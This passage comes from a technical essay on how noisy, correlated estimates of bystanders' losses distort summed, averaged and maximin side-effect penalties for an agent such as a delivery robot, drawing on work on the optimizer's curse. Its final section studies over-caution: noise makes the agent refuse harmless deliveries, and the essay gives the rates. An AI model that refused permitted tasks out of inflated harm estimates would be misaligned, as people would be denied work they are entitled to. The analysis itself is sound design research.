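where s is common to all bystanders, u_i belongs to one of them, and all are independent standard normal variables. Arbuzov uses this construction for firms whose hiring decisions err together. Since s is the same for everybody, it can't affect who has the largest estimate. When the true losses are equal, the selection depends on the u_i alone, and the bias shrinks to √(1 − ρ) times its value for independent errors. The table gives illustrative values for a hundred bystanders with equal losses and σ = 1.

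| Correlation | Effective number | Error of average | Bias of maximum | Spread of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.10 | 2.51 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 0.33 | 2.38 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.71 | 1.77 | 0.77 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.96 |

Correlation between errors makes the average much less precise. It makes the maximum less biased but also less predictable. When a hundred people lose the same amount, the maximum is practically never below the true loss if the errors are independent, but it is too low about 20% of the time if their correlation is 0.9.

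Even a correlation of 0.1 between errors more than triples the standard error of the total for a hundred people, from 10 to 33. This weakens the sum's main advantage, its ability to detect a small loss to everybody. With the same 5% rate of false alarms as before, the total detects a loss of 0.5 per person 45% of the time at a correlation of 0.1, instead of nearly always, and only 17% of the time at 0.5, about the same as the maximum. The maximum still detects a loss of 5 to one person 97% of the time at a correlation of 0.5, because a shared error moves everyone's estimates together and leaves the injured person's estimated loss well above the others'.

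The shared error s is fixed once training ends, so it acts as the same bias on every street. If every estimate is too low by b, the average and the maximum are also too low by b, and the total is too low by nb. The robot still picks the same resident as worst off. But the penalty for staying put remains zero, so the shared error changes how every other option compares with it. If the robot underestimates every loss by 0.5, the main street looks harmless on average under the summed penalty, and the maximin penalty is also too low by 0.5.

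The average correlation can also hide shared errors about a small group. Suppose ten of a hundred residents use wheelchairs, and the robot makes exactly the same error about all ten, while its other errors are independent. The average correlation over all pairs is only 0.009. If each wheelchair user loses 4, the robot has a 2.3% chance of putting all ten losses below 2. With independent errors that chance would be negligible, because at least one of the ten estimates would almost certainly be high enough to raise the maximum.

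### Using several models

Designers might try to remove the shared error by averaging estimates from several models. How well this works depends on how strongly the models' errors about the same person are correlated, and researchers have measured something close to this correlation for language models that act as judges.

Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise the number above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels products for online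 shops, 21 judge configurations counted as about 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between those from different families.

Better models do not necessarily make more independent mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the errors of ten judges built on small open-weight models had a correlation of 0.21, which made the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier judges doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the three frontier judges reached a more accurate majority verdict than the mixed panel of eleven, so a designer shouldn't choose models for independence alone.

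These judges chose between answers and did not estimate losses, so the exact correlations may not carry over. If they are roughly right, using a few different models would help a little, and using a dozen would hardly help more. Correlated errors also limit how much extra judges can reduce the error in a maximum. Arbuzov calculates how far the winner's score exceeds its true quality on a leaderboard of 20 equally good models. With one judge, the excess is 2.09. Ten judges reduce it to 0.66 if their preferences for particular models are independent, but only to 1.07 if those preferences have a correlation of 0.9. At that correlation, adding more judges never brings it below 0.89.

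Comparing the models with each other won't reveal an error they all share, because that error cancels out of every comparison. Arbuzov recommends testing models on cases with known answers. For the robot, that would mean finding out what some residents actually lost.

### Gross mistakes and heavy tails

Even a good model can fail completely on one person. Suppose each of the ten residents on the main street is delayed by half a minute, a loss of 0.5, but the robot records a loss of 30 for one of them because it enters seconds instead of minutes. In a second version of the example, it records −30 for that resident, a large gain. The other nine estimates are exact in both versions.

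| Summary | No mistake | One loss recorded as 30 | One loss recorded as −30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 0.5 | 30 | 0.5 |
| Total | 5 | 34.5 | −25.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 3.45 | −2.55 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An error of size E in one of n estimates moves the total by E and the average by E/n, in either direction. It moves the median no further than a neighboring estimate. A large enough upward error determines the maximum, whatever the other estimates are. A downward error lowers the maximum only if it affects the largest estimate, and then the maximum falls no further than the second-largest.

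A sum therefore gives limited protection against gross mistakes. The one wrong entry makes up 87% of the 34.5 total, and even the average of 3.45 outweighs a delivery worth 3. With a hundred residents, the average would be only 0.8, but the maximum would still be 30. The wrong entry of −30 is a problem only for the total and the average, where a false gain to one person cancels real losses to the other nine.

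The median is robust to both mistakes, but it doesn't protect individuals. In the alley, the median loss is zero however badly the robot treats the one resident who needs the ramp. An estimate of 30 might be a mistake or a real injury, and we can't tell which from the ten numbers alone. Any rule that automatically ignores a single extreme estimate will therefore also ignore a real case of extreme harm to one person.

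The sensitivity of power means to an error in one estimate also falls between that of the average and that of the maximum. A bound in Cousins implies that, with equal weights and nonnegative losses, an error of size E in one estimate moves the power mean by at most E/n^(1/p). For a hundred people, this limit is E/100 at p = 1, E/10 at p = 2 and 0.63E at p = 10.

One person's influence on a result also matters for privacy. Differential privacy requires that changing one person's data barely changes what an algorithm publishes. In *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, Jacobsen and Kohli (2026) study how to distribute aid under that requirement. They chose to maximize the sum of people's welfare, but also considered the egalitarian objective, which is the lowest welfare, and the Nash objective, which is the product of everyone's welfare. Either of these two can depend heavily on a single individual,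 since one person with a welfare of 0 makes the objective 0.

But in their model, welfare always lies between 0 and 1, so no one person can change the sum by more than 1. A penalty based on unlimited losses has no such bound. If a designer capped every loss at the same level, one error could change either the total or the maximum by at most the cap. The total would still be less sensitive relative to its range, because it can reach n times the cap.

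Errors are heavy-tailed when very large ones are more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose that each of a hundred independent estimates usually has a standard error of 1, but has a 1% chance of having a standard error of 10. The standard error of the total rises from 10 to 14. The bias of the maximum, when nobody loses anything, doubles from 2.5 to about 5.

The maximum also no longer reliably detects a severe loss to one person. To keep false alarms at 5%, a designer would have to raise its threshold from 3.3 to about 16, because harmless actions now often produce one huge estimate. The maximum then detects a loss of 5 to one person about 5% of the time, no more often than it flags a harmless action, compared with 96% under normal errors. The loss would have to be about 18 for the maximum to detect it 95% of the time. The total detects the loss of 5 about 9% of the time, but it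 still detects a loss of 0.5 to everybody 97% of the time.

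## The order of averaging, ignoring gains and aggregating

The calculations so far put one estimate per bystander directly into a sum or a maximum, and counted gains as well as losses. An agent built on *Be Considerate* holds several candidate value functions and has to average over them, and its designer may also want it to ignore gains. Each of these steps can come before or after the aggregation, and the same estimates give different penalties depending on the order.

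### Counting only losses

Under Equation 1, the plain weighted sum, an agent earns reward by helping people, so it can make up for harming one person by benefiting another. Alamdari and colleagues also propose a version that only discourages harm:

r_neg = α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ_V P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀))  (Equation 3)

Here s₀ is the initial state. The agent loses reward if a candidate V is lower at the final state s′ than at s₀, but gets no extra reward if V is higher. The minimum equals V(s₀) − max(0, V(s₀) − V(s′)), and the agent can't change V(s₀), so Equation 3 is equivalent to penalizing losses and ignoring gains.

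Alamdari and colleagues show the difference between Equations 1 and 3 in a grid where six agents want to play with the same doll, and the first must decide where to leave it. Under Equation 1, the first agent moves the doll closer to most of the others. Under Equation 3, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make agent 6 worse off. They add that an agent might still do harm and then just enough good to offset it. Equation 3 allows this within any one candidate value function, including one that represents a whole group.

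Setting gains to zero also stops errors from canceling. Suppose an action leaves a bystander exactly as well off as before, and the estimated change has normal noise with standard deviation σ. Half the time the error looks like a gain, and the agent ignores it. The other half it looks like a loss, which averages σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ. The average penalty is therefore

E[max(0, ε)] = ½ · σ√(2/π) = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.40σ

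The next table shows the average penalty for ten unharmed people with independent errors and σ = 1. All the true values are zero, so every entry is bias.

| Rule | Gains counted | Gains ignored for each person | Gains ignored after aggregating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0 | 3.99 | 1.26 |
| Average | 0 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Largest | 1.54 | 1.54 | 1.54 |

Ignoring each person's gains biases the sum upward. The total for ten unharmed people averages 4, which is more than the delivery is worth. The maximum hardly changes, because the largest of ten errors is almost always positive. Adding first and then ignoring any net gain produces a smaller bias, which grows with √n instead of n, but it lets one resident's gain offset another's loss.

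The bias is smaller for people who actually lose something. Its size follows from Clark's formula for the larger of two variables, with one fixed at zero. With σ = 1, the bias is 0.20 at a loss of 0.5, 0.08 at a loss of 1 and almost zero at a loss of 4. The bias is enough to reverse the robot's ranking. On average, the estimated total rises from 5 to 7.0 for the main street and from 4 to 7.6 for the alley, where nine unharmed residents add 0.40 each.

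The robot can still detect harm about as well as before. With a hundred people nearby, a designer could raise the alarm threshold until harmless actions again exceed it 5% of the time. The total of the positive estimates would then detect a loss of 5 to one person about 18% of the time, compared with 13% for the ordinary total, and a loss of 0.5 to everybody almost every time. The problem is that the penalty now grows with the number of people nearby even when nobody is hurt.

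Designers of other side-effect penalties face the same choice. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) treats it as a separate design decision, between a "truncated difference" that penalizes only decreases in value and an "absolute difference" that penalizes every change. With the absolute difference, errors in both directions add to the penalty, and the average penalty for an unharmed bystander doubles to 0.80σ.

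### Errors that cancel against the baseline

Throughout, σ is the noise in the estimated *change*, which can be much smaller than the noise in the values because Equation 3 uses the same V for the initial and final states. If V is 5 units too high for a resident in every state, the difference between two states is still correct. Even if V has the wrong scale, the estimated loss for a resident who lost nothing is still zero.

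Only errors that differ between the two states can turn an unharmed resident into an apparent victim. If each value has an error with standard deviation τ, and the two errors have correlation ρ, then

σ = τ√(2(1 − ρ))

With independent errors, σ is 1.41τ and the average penalty for an unharmed bystander is 0.56τ. At a correlation of 0.9 between the errors, these fall to 0.45τ and 0.18τ. An agent that valued the baseline with one model and the outcome with another would lose much of this reduction.

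Randomness in the environment can also distort the estimate. The method in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* simulates two runs toward a possible future goal, one from the agent's state and one from the baseline state, and gives credit only when both have arrived. In a deterministic environment, this credit equals the smaller of the two values, as in Equation 3. In a random environment, the two runs are separate draws, so one may take longer than the other even if they start from identical states. Suppose the goal is equally likely to take one step or three from a certain state, and each step multiplies its value by 0.9. The state is worth 0.81 on its own, but it gets only 0.77 when compared with an identical baseline state, although the agent has changed nothing.

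### The worst expected loss and the expected worst loss

Suppose an action will make one of two people lose 10 units, and the agent thinks each is equally likely to be the one who loses. Each person's expected loss is 5, so the worst expected loss is 5. But somebody is certain to lose 10, so the expected worst loss is 10. Equation 5 computes the worst expected loss, because it averages over the candidate value functions for each person before identifying the worst-off person.

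A plain sum gives 10 either way, because the expected losses are 5 + 5 and the actual losses total 10 whoever is hit. The expected value of a total always equals the total of the expected values (linearity of expectation). *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) uses this to show that total welfare doesn't depend on whether one averages first. Sums are unusual in this respect. In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, Myerson (1981) proved that only utilitarian rules satisfy both a linearity condition and the requirement that no available alternative be better for everyone than the one chosen.

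Jensen's inequality implies that the expected worst loss is at least the worst expected loss. The gap depends on how the two people's risks are related. Suppose each person has a 50% chance of losing 10. The expected worst loss is 7.5 if their losses are independent and 5 if either both lose or neither does. The worst expected loss is 5 and the expected total loss is 10 in both cases. An agent that has only separate probabilities for each person, as in Equation 5, therefore can't calculate the expected worst loss without further assumptions.

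The delivery robot could easily be in this position. Suppose it knows that one of the ten residents depends on the ramp but doesn't know which. Each resident's expected loss in the alley is then 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 that everybody loses on the main street. If the robot averages over its uncertainty first, the maximin penalty is lower for the alley, as is the average penalty across residents. If it averages last, the maximin penalty is 4 for the alley and 0.5 for the main street. So a maximin rule applied to expected losses protects the worst-off person only if the agent has some idea who that is.

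Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, study the same distinction in deciding where to build a facility that people want close to home. Suppose two people live 2 units apart. If a coin toss decides whose home gets the facility, each has an expected distance of 1, but one of them always ends up 2 units away. Building it halfway puts both exactly 1 unit away. The maximum expected distance is 1 under both plans, but the expected maximum distance is 2 with the coin toss and 1 with the halfway point. The order also affects what is achievable when people live along a line and the procedure must give them no reason to lie about where they live. Tossing a coin between the two outermost homes minimizes the maximum expected distance, but no such procedure can guarantee an expected maximum distance below 1.5 times the optimum.

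### Ex ante and ex post fairness

Welfare economists call the first approach ex ante and the second ex post. The difference is whether one considers people's preferences before or after the uncertainty is resolved (Mongin and Pivato 2018).

The usual argument for the ex ante side is that chances matter. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, discuss Peter Diamond's example of a government with one indivisible good and two identical citizens. One citizen ends up with nothing whether the government chooses who gets the good or tosses a coin, but many people would prefer the coin toss because it gives both a fair chance. Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, cites an experiment in which 60 people could keep one euro, give it to the Red Cross or let chance decide, and a quarter let chance decide.

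In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) argues for the ex post side with a climate change example. In one scenario the high latitudes gain and the low latitudes suffer, and in the other the reverse happens. Both outcomes are much worse than no climate change because they are so unequal. Yet nobody's expected welfare falls, since everybody might gain, so the change counts as harmless under an ex ante rule. The ex ante rule has the same flaw in the two-person example. The agent's penalty is 5, but it would rise to 10 if the agent learned who was going to be hurt, whichever person it was. It seems unreasonable to ignore a conclusion that any further information would lead to.

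For harm to bystanders, Fleurbaey's argument seems stronger. The fair chance in Diamond's example comes from a real coin toss. There is no lottery in the alley, because the resident who needs the ramp is already a particular person and will certainly be blocked, and only the robot is uncertain. Fleurbaey similarly says that in most practical cases risk amounts to ignorance of the relevant facts.

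But under the ex post approach, people whom a choice doesn't affect can change how its options rank, a drawback that Fleurbaey takes seriously. Suppose Ann faces either a certain loss of 2 or a coin toss between losing 0 and losing 4. If she is the only person involved, the expected worst loss is 2 in both cases. Now add Bob, who loses 2 whatever happens. The certain option still scores 2, but the gamble scores 3, because the worst loss is now either 2 or 4, depending on the coin. Bob's presence makes the gamble rank below the certain loss, although it doesn't change what Ann stands to lose.

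Saito's model combines the two approaches, giving weight δ to the value of the expected outcome and 1 − δ to the expected value of the outcome. Saito built it for a partly self-interested person, but a designer could use the formula for a maximin penalty. With δ = 0.5, the penalty in the two-person example would be 7.5. Fleurbaey objected to earlier mixtures of this kind because they combine the drawbacks of both approaches.

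Estimation error gives a designer a separate, practical reason to average first. Suppose the agent has 25 candidate valuations for each of ten unharmed residents, all with independent errors of standard deviation σ. If it averages each resident's candidates and then takes the largest loss, the bias is 1.54σ/√25, or about 0.31σ. If it takes the largest loss in each of 25 scenarios and then averages those, the bias remains 1.54σ however many scenarios it uses. Equation 3 also ignores gains separately for each candidate, so the average penalty for an unharmed resident stays at 0.40σ. Averaging the 25 candidates first would reduce it to 0.08σ.

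Averaging first thus removes noise, but also real risks to people the agent can't identify. The candidates may disagree about who will be harmed because the agent's estimates are poor or because somebody will be harmed and the agent doesn't know who, and their disagreement doesn't show which.

### Taking the worst hypothesis

A designer can also skip the averaging and use the most pessimistic candidate:

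r_worst = α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · min_{V: P(V) > 0} V(s′)  (Equation 2)

Alamdari and colleagues suggest this may help avoid rare disasters. The probabilities now only determine which candidates count, so a candidate with a probability of one in a million has as much influence as one that is almost certainly right.

Adding a candidate can therefore lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. If the candidates are guesses about one resident with independent normal errors, the lowest guess is too low, on average, by as much as the largest estimate is too high when the same number of losses are all equal. For a thousand guesses, that is 3.24σ. Sampling more of these guesses would make the average in Equation 1 more accurate, but under Equation 2 it makes the agent more pessimistic, by an amount that depends partly on how much computing time the designer had.

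Equation 2 also treats a second guess about one resident like a second resident. In the doll example, each candidate stood for a different agent, so Equation 2 worked as a maximin rule, and the first agent left the doll where the farthest agent would have the shortest walk. Suppose instead that the robot has ten guesses about one resident and one guess about each of the nine others. If all the true values and error sizes are equal, the resident with ten guesses sets the penalty 10 times out of 19, only because that resident has more entries.

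How the extra pessimism affects the robot's choice depends on whether the designer uses values or losses. Equation 2 uses values, so a pessimistic new candidate can lower the value of staying put as well as that of making the delivery. If it assigns −100 to every outcome and no other candidate goes that low, all the options tie, and the robot makes no use of the candidates that do distinguish between them. If losses are measured against the no-op, staying put has a loss of zero under every candidate. Adding a candidate to the uncertainty set, the collection of candidates that the designer allows, can therefore make the delivery look worse but cannot do the same to staying put.

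## Choosing the action with the lowest estimated penalty

An agent estimates penalties to compare actions, and it usually takes the action with the lowest estimate. An action can have the lowest estimate because it does little harm or because the agent underestimated its harm. The agent is therefore more likely to have underestimated the penalty for the action it chooses than for one picked at random.

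### The optimizer's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect in a 2006 paper on decision analysis, *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, three options are each worth exactly zero, and an analyst's estimates of them have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The analyst picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is also 0.85. It rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten. The largest of ten estimated losses also has a bias of 1.54, because the arithmetic is the same.

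The general proof takes two steps, which Ben-Haim (2019) sets out in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Write v for a true value and v̂ for its estimate. Let c be the option the analyst chooses and b the option that is truly best. Then

v̂_c − v_c ≥ v̂_c − v_b ≥ v̂_b − v_b

The left inequality holds because no option is worth more than b, and the right one because no estimate is higher than the one for c. If the estimates are unbiased, the last term averages zero, so the disappointment on the left averages at least zero. The errors don't have to be normal or independent.

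Disappointment shrinks when the options are further apart in value, because the analyst picks the best one more often. Smith and Winkler simulated three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, but an error in the simulation made the published disappointments too small. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives the corrected figures.

| Separation Δ | Chance of choosing the best option | Disappointment, 2006 | Disappointment, corrected |
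|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The old figures still circulate, and Ben-Haim's notes reproduce them. They closely match a different quantity, the average gap between the winning estimate and the value of the option that is truly best. Berman and colleagues call this gap the global winner's curse. The corrected figures measure the gap between the winning estimate and the true value of the option actually chosen, which they call the selective winner's curse. The two are linked by an identity:

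selective winner's curse = global winner's curse + regret

Regret is the value lost by not choosing the best option. At Δ = 1, average regret is 0.54 − 0.22 = 0.32. With unbiased estimates, the global winner's curse is never negative on average, so expected disappointment is at least as large as expected regret. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, states the result in this form.

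### Choosing the lowest total

When an agent chooses the action with the lowest estimated penalty, that estimate is too low on average. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) uses Jensen's inequality to show that the true cost of the decision with the lowest estimated cost is, on average, higher than its estimate.

Suppose k actions do the same harm to n bystanders, and the errors in the estimates for each bystander are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. Each estimated total then has a standard error of σ√n. On average, the lowest total understates the harm by σ√n times the expected maximum of k standard normal variables, which is 1.16 for five actions. With ten people, five actions and σ = 1, the total is 3.7 too low on average, and the average loss per person is 0.37 too low. With twenty actions, these figures rise to 5.9 and 0.59. For the delivery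 robot, understating the total by 3.7 is an error larger than the value of the delivery.

An agent that acts only when its estimate is favorable can be misled even if it has only one action to consider. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, consider a single change that is truly harmful by one standard error. The estimate is right on average over all cases, but in the cases where the change is accepted because it looks beneficial, the estimate is too favorable by an average of 1.53 standard errors.

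Hu and Tang also measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small test set. After the first rewrite, only 4–39% were real improvements, depending on the setting. With 16 test items, the final instructions scored 13–20 percentage points higher on the test set than on questions held back from selection. With 256 items, the gap was 1–5 points.

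The agent may still have made the right choice. A post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the curse makes the estimate of the result too optimistic but does not make the decision a bad one. In its example, a decision-maker takes the best-looking option in each of many situations, and averaging the estimates for those options overstates the value of the whole plan. Similarly, a designer who added up a robot's estimated summed penalties over a month would understate the harm it had done.

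### Two opposing selections under maximin

With a maximin penalty, the agent scores each action by its largest estimated loss, which tends to overstate the harm. It then picks the action with the smallest penalty, which tends to understate the harm. The resulting estimate for the chosen action can be too high or too low.

We can calculate it for k actions and n bystanders if all the true losses are equal and all the errors are independent and normal. Let x be an error measured in units of σ, and let Φ be the standard normal distribution function. One action's largest error is below x with probability Φ(x)^n, because all n errors must be below x. It is above x with probability 1 − Φ(x)^n. The smallest of the k maxima is above x only if all of them are, which has probability (1 − Φ(x)^n)^k. Setting this to one half gives the median error in the chosen action's worst loss:

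Φ(x)^n = 1 − 2^(−1/k)

The table shows illustrative solutions. Positive numbers mean that the agent overstates the harm of the action it chooses.

| Bystanders | 1 action | 2 actions | 5 actions | 20 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.54 | +0.10 | −0.36 | −0.90 |
| 3 | +0.82 | +0.42 | +0.01 | −0.46 |
| 10 | +1.50 | +1.20 | +0.90 | +0.56 |
| 100 | +2.46 | +2.25 | +2.05 | +1.84 |

The estimated worst loss is typically 0.90σ too high with ten people and five actions, and 0.90σ too low with two people and twenty actions. The estimated average loss is always too low after selection, by a mean of 0.37σ in the first case and 1.32σ in the second. So with ten people and five actions, the average has the smaller error, but it underestimates harm.

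The number of people matters much more than the number of actions. The two selections cancel when x = 0, which requires about 0.69 × 2^n actions. This number doubles with each additional person, from roughly 5 for three people to 710 for ten and a thirty-digit number for a hundred. If a robot is choosing among a few routes on a busy street and everybody loses about the same amount, it will almost certainly overstate the worst loss.

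Machine learning researchers use the same cancellation deliberately. Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, updates its values using the highest estimate among the next available actions, so the values tend to be too high. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, keep N separate estimates for each action, take the lowest of them, and then pick the action for which it is highest. With the signs reversed, this is the maximin calculation. They assume that all M actions are equally good and that the errors are uniformly distributed between −τ and τ. Ignoring discounting, the average bias is then

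τ(1 − 2t), where t = M! / [(M + 1/N)(M − 1 + 1/N) … (1 + 1/N)]

With a single estimate per action, the bias is τ(M − 1)/(M + 1), which is positive, and it falls toward −τ as N grows. With five actions and three estimates per action, the bias is almost zero, which agrees with the table above even though the errors have a different distribution. Lan and colleagues can choose N to suit the number of actions, but the number of bystanders depends on who is on the street.

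The cancellation also depends on the losses being similar. Suppose each of five alleys blocks a different resident, causing that resident a true loss of 8, and nobody else loses anything. With σ = 1, the largest estimate for each alley is practically always the blocked resident's, and that estimate is unbiased. The only remaining bias comes from choosing the alley with the lowest estimate, which makes the estimated worst loss 1.16 too low on average. A maximin agent therefore tends to overstate mild harm to everybody, but it understates severe harm to one person when every option has such a victim.

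When several agents plan together, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. *QSIM* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the upper limit on the bias from picking the best joint action therefore grows with the square root of the number of agents. Ten robots with three routes each have 59,049 joint plans, and the limit is 4.7σ, compared with 1.5σ for one robot. By the formula above, with that many plans a maximin penalty would understate the worst loss among up to sixteen people. Both calculations assume that the joint plans have independent errors, but plans that differ in only one robot's route would share most of their errors, so the real effect should be smaller.

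### Wrong forecasts and wrong choices

An error in the forecast doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong choice. If the robot overstates the worst loss by 1.54 on every route, it still ranks the routes correctly. Arbuzov notes the same about leaderboards, where a bias that raises every model's score by the same amount can't change which model wins.

To see how often noise leads to a wrong choice, suppose an agent compares two actions that affect the same people. Everybody loses the same amount under the better action. Under the worse one, either everybody loses 0.5 more or one person loses 3 more. Both the average and the maximum loss are lower for the better action, so any mistake comes from the noise. If the errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the difference between the two estimated averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n), or 0.447 for ten people and σ = 1. When everybody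 loses 0.5 more, choosing the lower estimated average picks the better action with probability Φ(0.5/0.447), or 87%. When one person loses 3 more, the average loss rises by only 0.3, and the probability falls to Φ(0.3/0.447), or 75%. The maximin figures in this illustrative table come from numerical integration.

| Extra harm from the worse action | People | Average is right | Maximin is right |
|---|---|---|---|
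| 0.5 to everybody | 10 | 87% | 73% |
| 3 to one person | 10 | 75% | 92% |
| 0.5 to everybody | 100 | over 99.9% | 80% |
| 3 to one person | 100 | 58% | 80% |

With a hundred people, choosing by the average penalty gives the right action almost every time when the extra harm falls on everybody, but only slightly more than half the time when it falls on one person. Choosing by maximin gives the right action about 80% of the time in both cases.

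In the delivery example, the two rules favor different routes, so we have to judge each by its own standard. If the robot considers only the main street and the alley, the maximin penalty makes it choose the main street, which is correct under maximin, about 96% of the time. The average makes it choose the alley, which has the lower average loss, only 59% of the time. These mistakes are small by the average's standard, because the routes' average losses differ by just 0.1.

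Maximin does worse when its bias differs between actions. Suppose the resident who needs the ramp loses 1.5 instead of 4. The worst loss is still higher in the alley than on the main street, where everybody loses 0.5. But the main street's larger bias raises its estimated worst loss to 2.04 on average, compared with about 1.96 for the alley. The robot picks the alley 55% of the time, so by the maximin standard it does worse than if it chose between the two at random.

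The action with the lowest estimated penalty can also be a bad choice when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people who optimize will be disappointed but will still get better results on average. This is true if the estimates are unbiased and equally noisy, but can be false otherwise. Suppose the robot knows that a familiar route has a penalty of exactly 0.5. Nine unfamiliar routes each have a true penalty of 1, and their estimates have a standard error of 3. The robot takes the familiar route only if all nine other estimates are above 0.5, which happens 0.6% of the time. If it chose at random, it would take that route 10% of the time.

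Errors shared between actions bias the chosen action's estimate less than independent errors do. Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper illustrates this with two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If both errors are always the same, the chosen option's estimate is too high 50% of the time, compared with 75% when the errors are independent, so the bias disappears.

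For the robot, this would happen if it misjudged each resident by the same amount on every route. Under the average, these errors would cancel when the robot compared routes, so it would always rank them correctly. Under maximin, it would also rank them correctly whenever one route is 0.5 worse for everyone. If one route is 3 worse for one of ten residents, the robot would never reverse the ranking, but the routes would tie about one time in ten, when another resident has the largest estimate on both.

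Forecasting accurately and choosing well can require different methods. In simulated experiments with two treatments, Berman and colleagues found that uncorrected averages led to the least regret whenever the treatments differed. Some corrections gave better forecasts, especially when the treatments were similar. Minimizing regret only requires identifying the better treatment, so it makes sense to use all the data for that. Methods that split the data use only part of it to choose and keep the rest for an unbiased forecast.

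### When the model itself is biased

So far, the estimates for individual losses have been unbiased, and only selection has made the results too high or too low. If the agent's model is biased for some actions, the agent may find exactly those actions when it looks for the lowest penalty.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show this in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* with an example that has no noise. An analyst sets a treatment level between 0 and 1. The outcome rises in a straight line up to, say, 0.9 and then falls to zero at 1. The analyst fits a straight line from the origin to unlimited data. The line fits well over most of the range but keeps rising, so the analyst picks 1. The model predicts 95% of the best possible outcome, and the real outcome is zero. Fitting a second model to fresh data wouldn't reveal the error, because it would produce the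 same line.

Bastani and colleagues also simulated a real problem, assigning refugees to cities so that more of them find work. In the simulation, no assignment could do better than a random one. The usual method, which uses a predictive model to evaluate the assignments, still estimated gains in employment of about 60%. Published studies of refugee matching had reported gains of 22–75%. They then surveyed 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that estimated a model and used it to improve a decision. All but two evaluated the decision with a predictive model, and 35 used the same model they had used to choose it.

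A robot could make the same mistake with a model that predicts losses accurately on the streets it normally uses. If the model underestimates losses in a few alleys the robot has rarely visited, those alleys will have the lowest estimated penalties. *SAFER* describes the same tendency in driving, where maximizing an estimated value leads the planner to favor maneuvers that its data typically don't cover. It also shows that, however many candidates the planner considers, its regret is at most the sum of the absolute errors for the candidate it chose and the best candidate. A low average error over all actions therefore doesn't guarantee low regret, because the error may still be large for the action the agent picks.

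### Which losses to measure more carefully

If the robot can collect more data before it chooses, it doesn't have to measure every loss equally well. Li, Wan and Hong (2025), in *Sequential Additivity in Distributionally Robust Ranking and Selection*, study a problem with the same structure as maximin. There are k options and m scenarios, and the aim is to find the option whose worst scenario has the lowest average loss. They prove that any method certain to find it eventually must keep sampling all m scenarios for the best option and at least one scenario for each of the others. The minimum is therefore k + m − 1 of the km combinations of option and scenario.

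If we treat each bystander as a scenario, a robot with five routes and ten residents would need to keep measuring 14 losses instead of 50. To accept a route, it has to check that none of the ten residents loses too much. To reject a route, it only has to find one resident, not necessarily the one who loses most, who loses more than anybody does on the best route.

The robot has to work out which route is best as it goes. Li, Wan and Hong analyze a simple procedure that starts by measuring each option once in each scenario. In each later round, it measures every scenario again for the option that currently looks best, but only the apparent worst scenario for each other option. If the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed, the probability of a wrong final choice falls exponentially as the number of measurements grows. Because the procedure keeps measuring the option that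 looks best, it tends to correct an estimate that looked good only by luck.

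## Over-caution and unstable behavior

The baseline fixes the delivery robot's penalty for staying put at zero. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give this guaranteed zero as one reason for choosing such a baseline. But every route has ten noisy estimates, and a maximin penalty on average overestimates the harm, so the robot tends to stay put too often.

### The bias toward doing nothing

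Suppose a task is worth R and the designer multiplies the penalty by a weight w. An agent choosing between one action and doing nothing will act only if R exceeds w times the largest estimated loss. When the action harms nobody and σ = 1, this threshold averages 1.54w for ten bystanders, 2.51w for a hundred and 3.24w for a thousand. The robot's delivery is worth 3 and its penalty has a weight of 1, so on average a harmless delivery looks worthwhile near a hundred people but not near a thousand.

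Individual decisions vary around these averages. The next table gives illustrative probabilities for a robot that compares one route with staying put, assuming independent normal errors with σ = 1.

| Bystanders | Refuses a harmless delivery, maximin | Refuses a harmless delivery, total | Delivers though one person loses 5, maximin | Delivers though one person loses 5, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
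| 10 | 1% | 17% | 2% | 26% |
| 100 | 13% | 38% | 2% | 42% |
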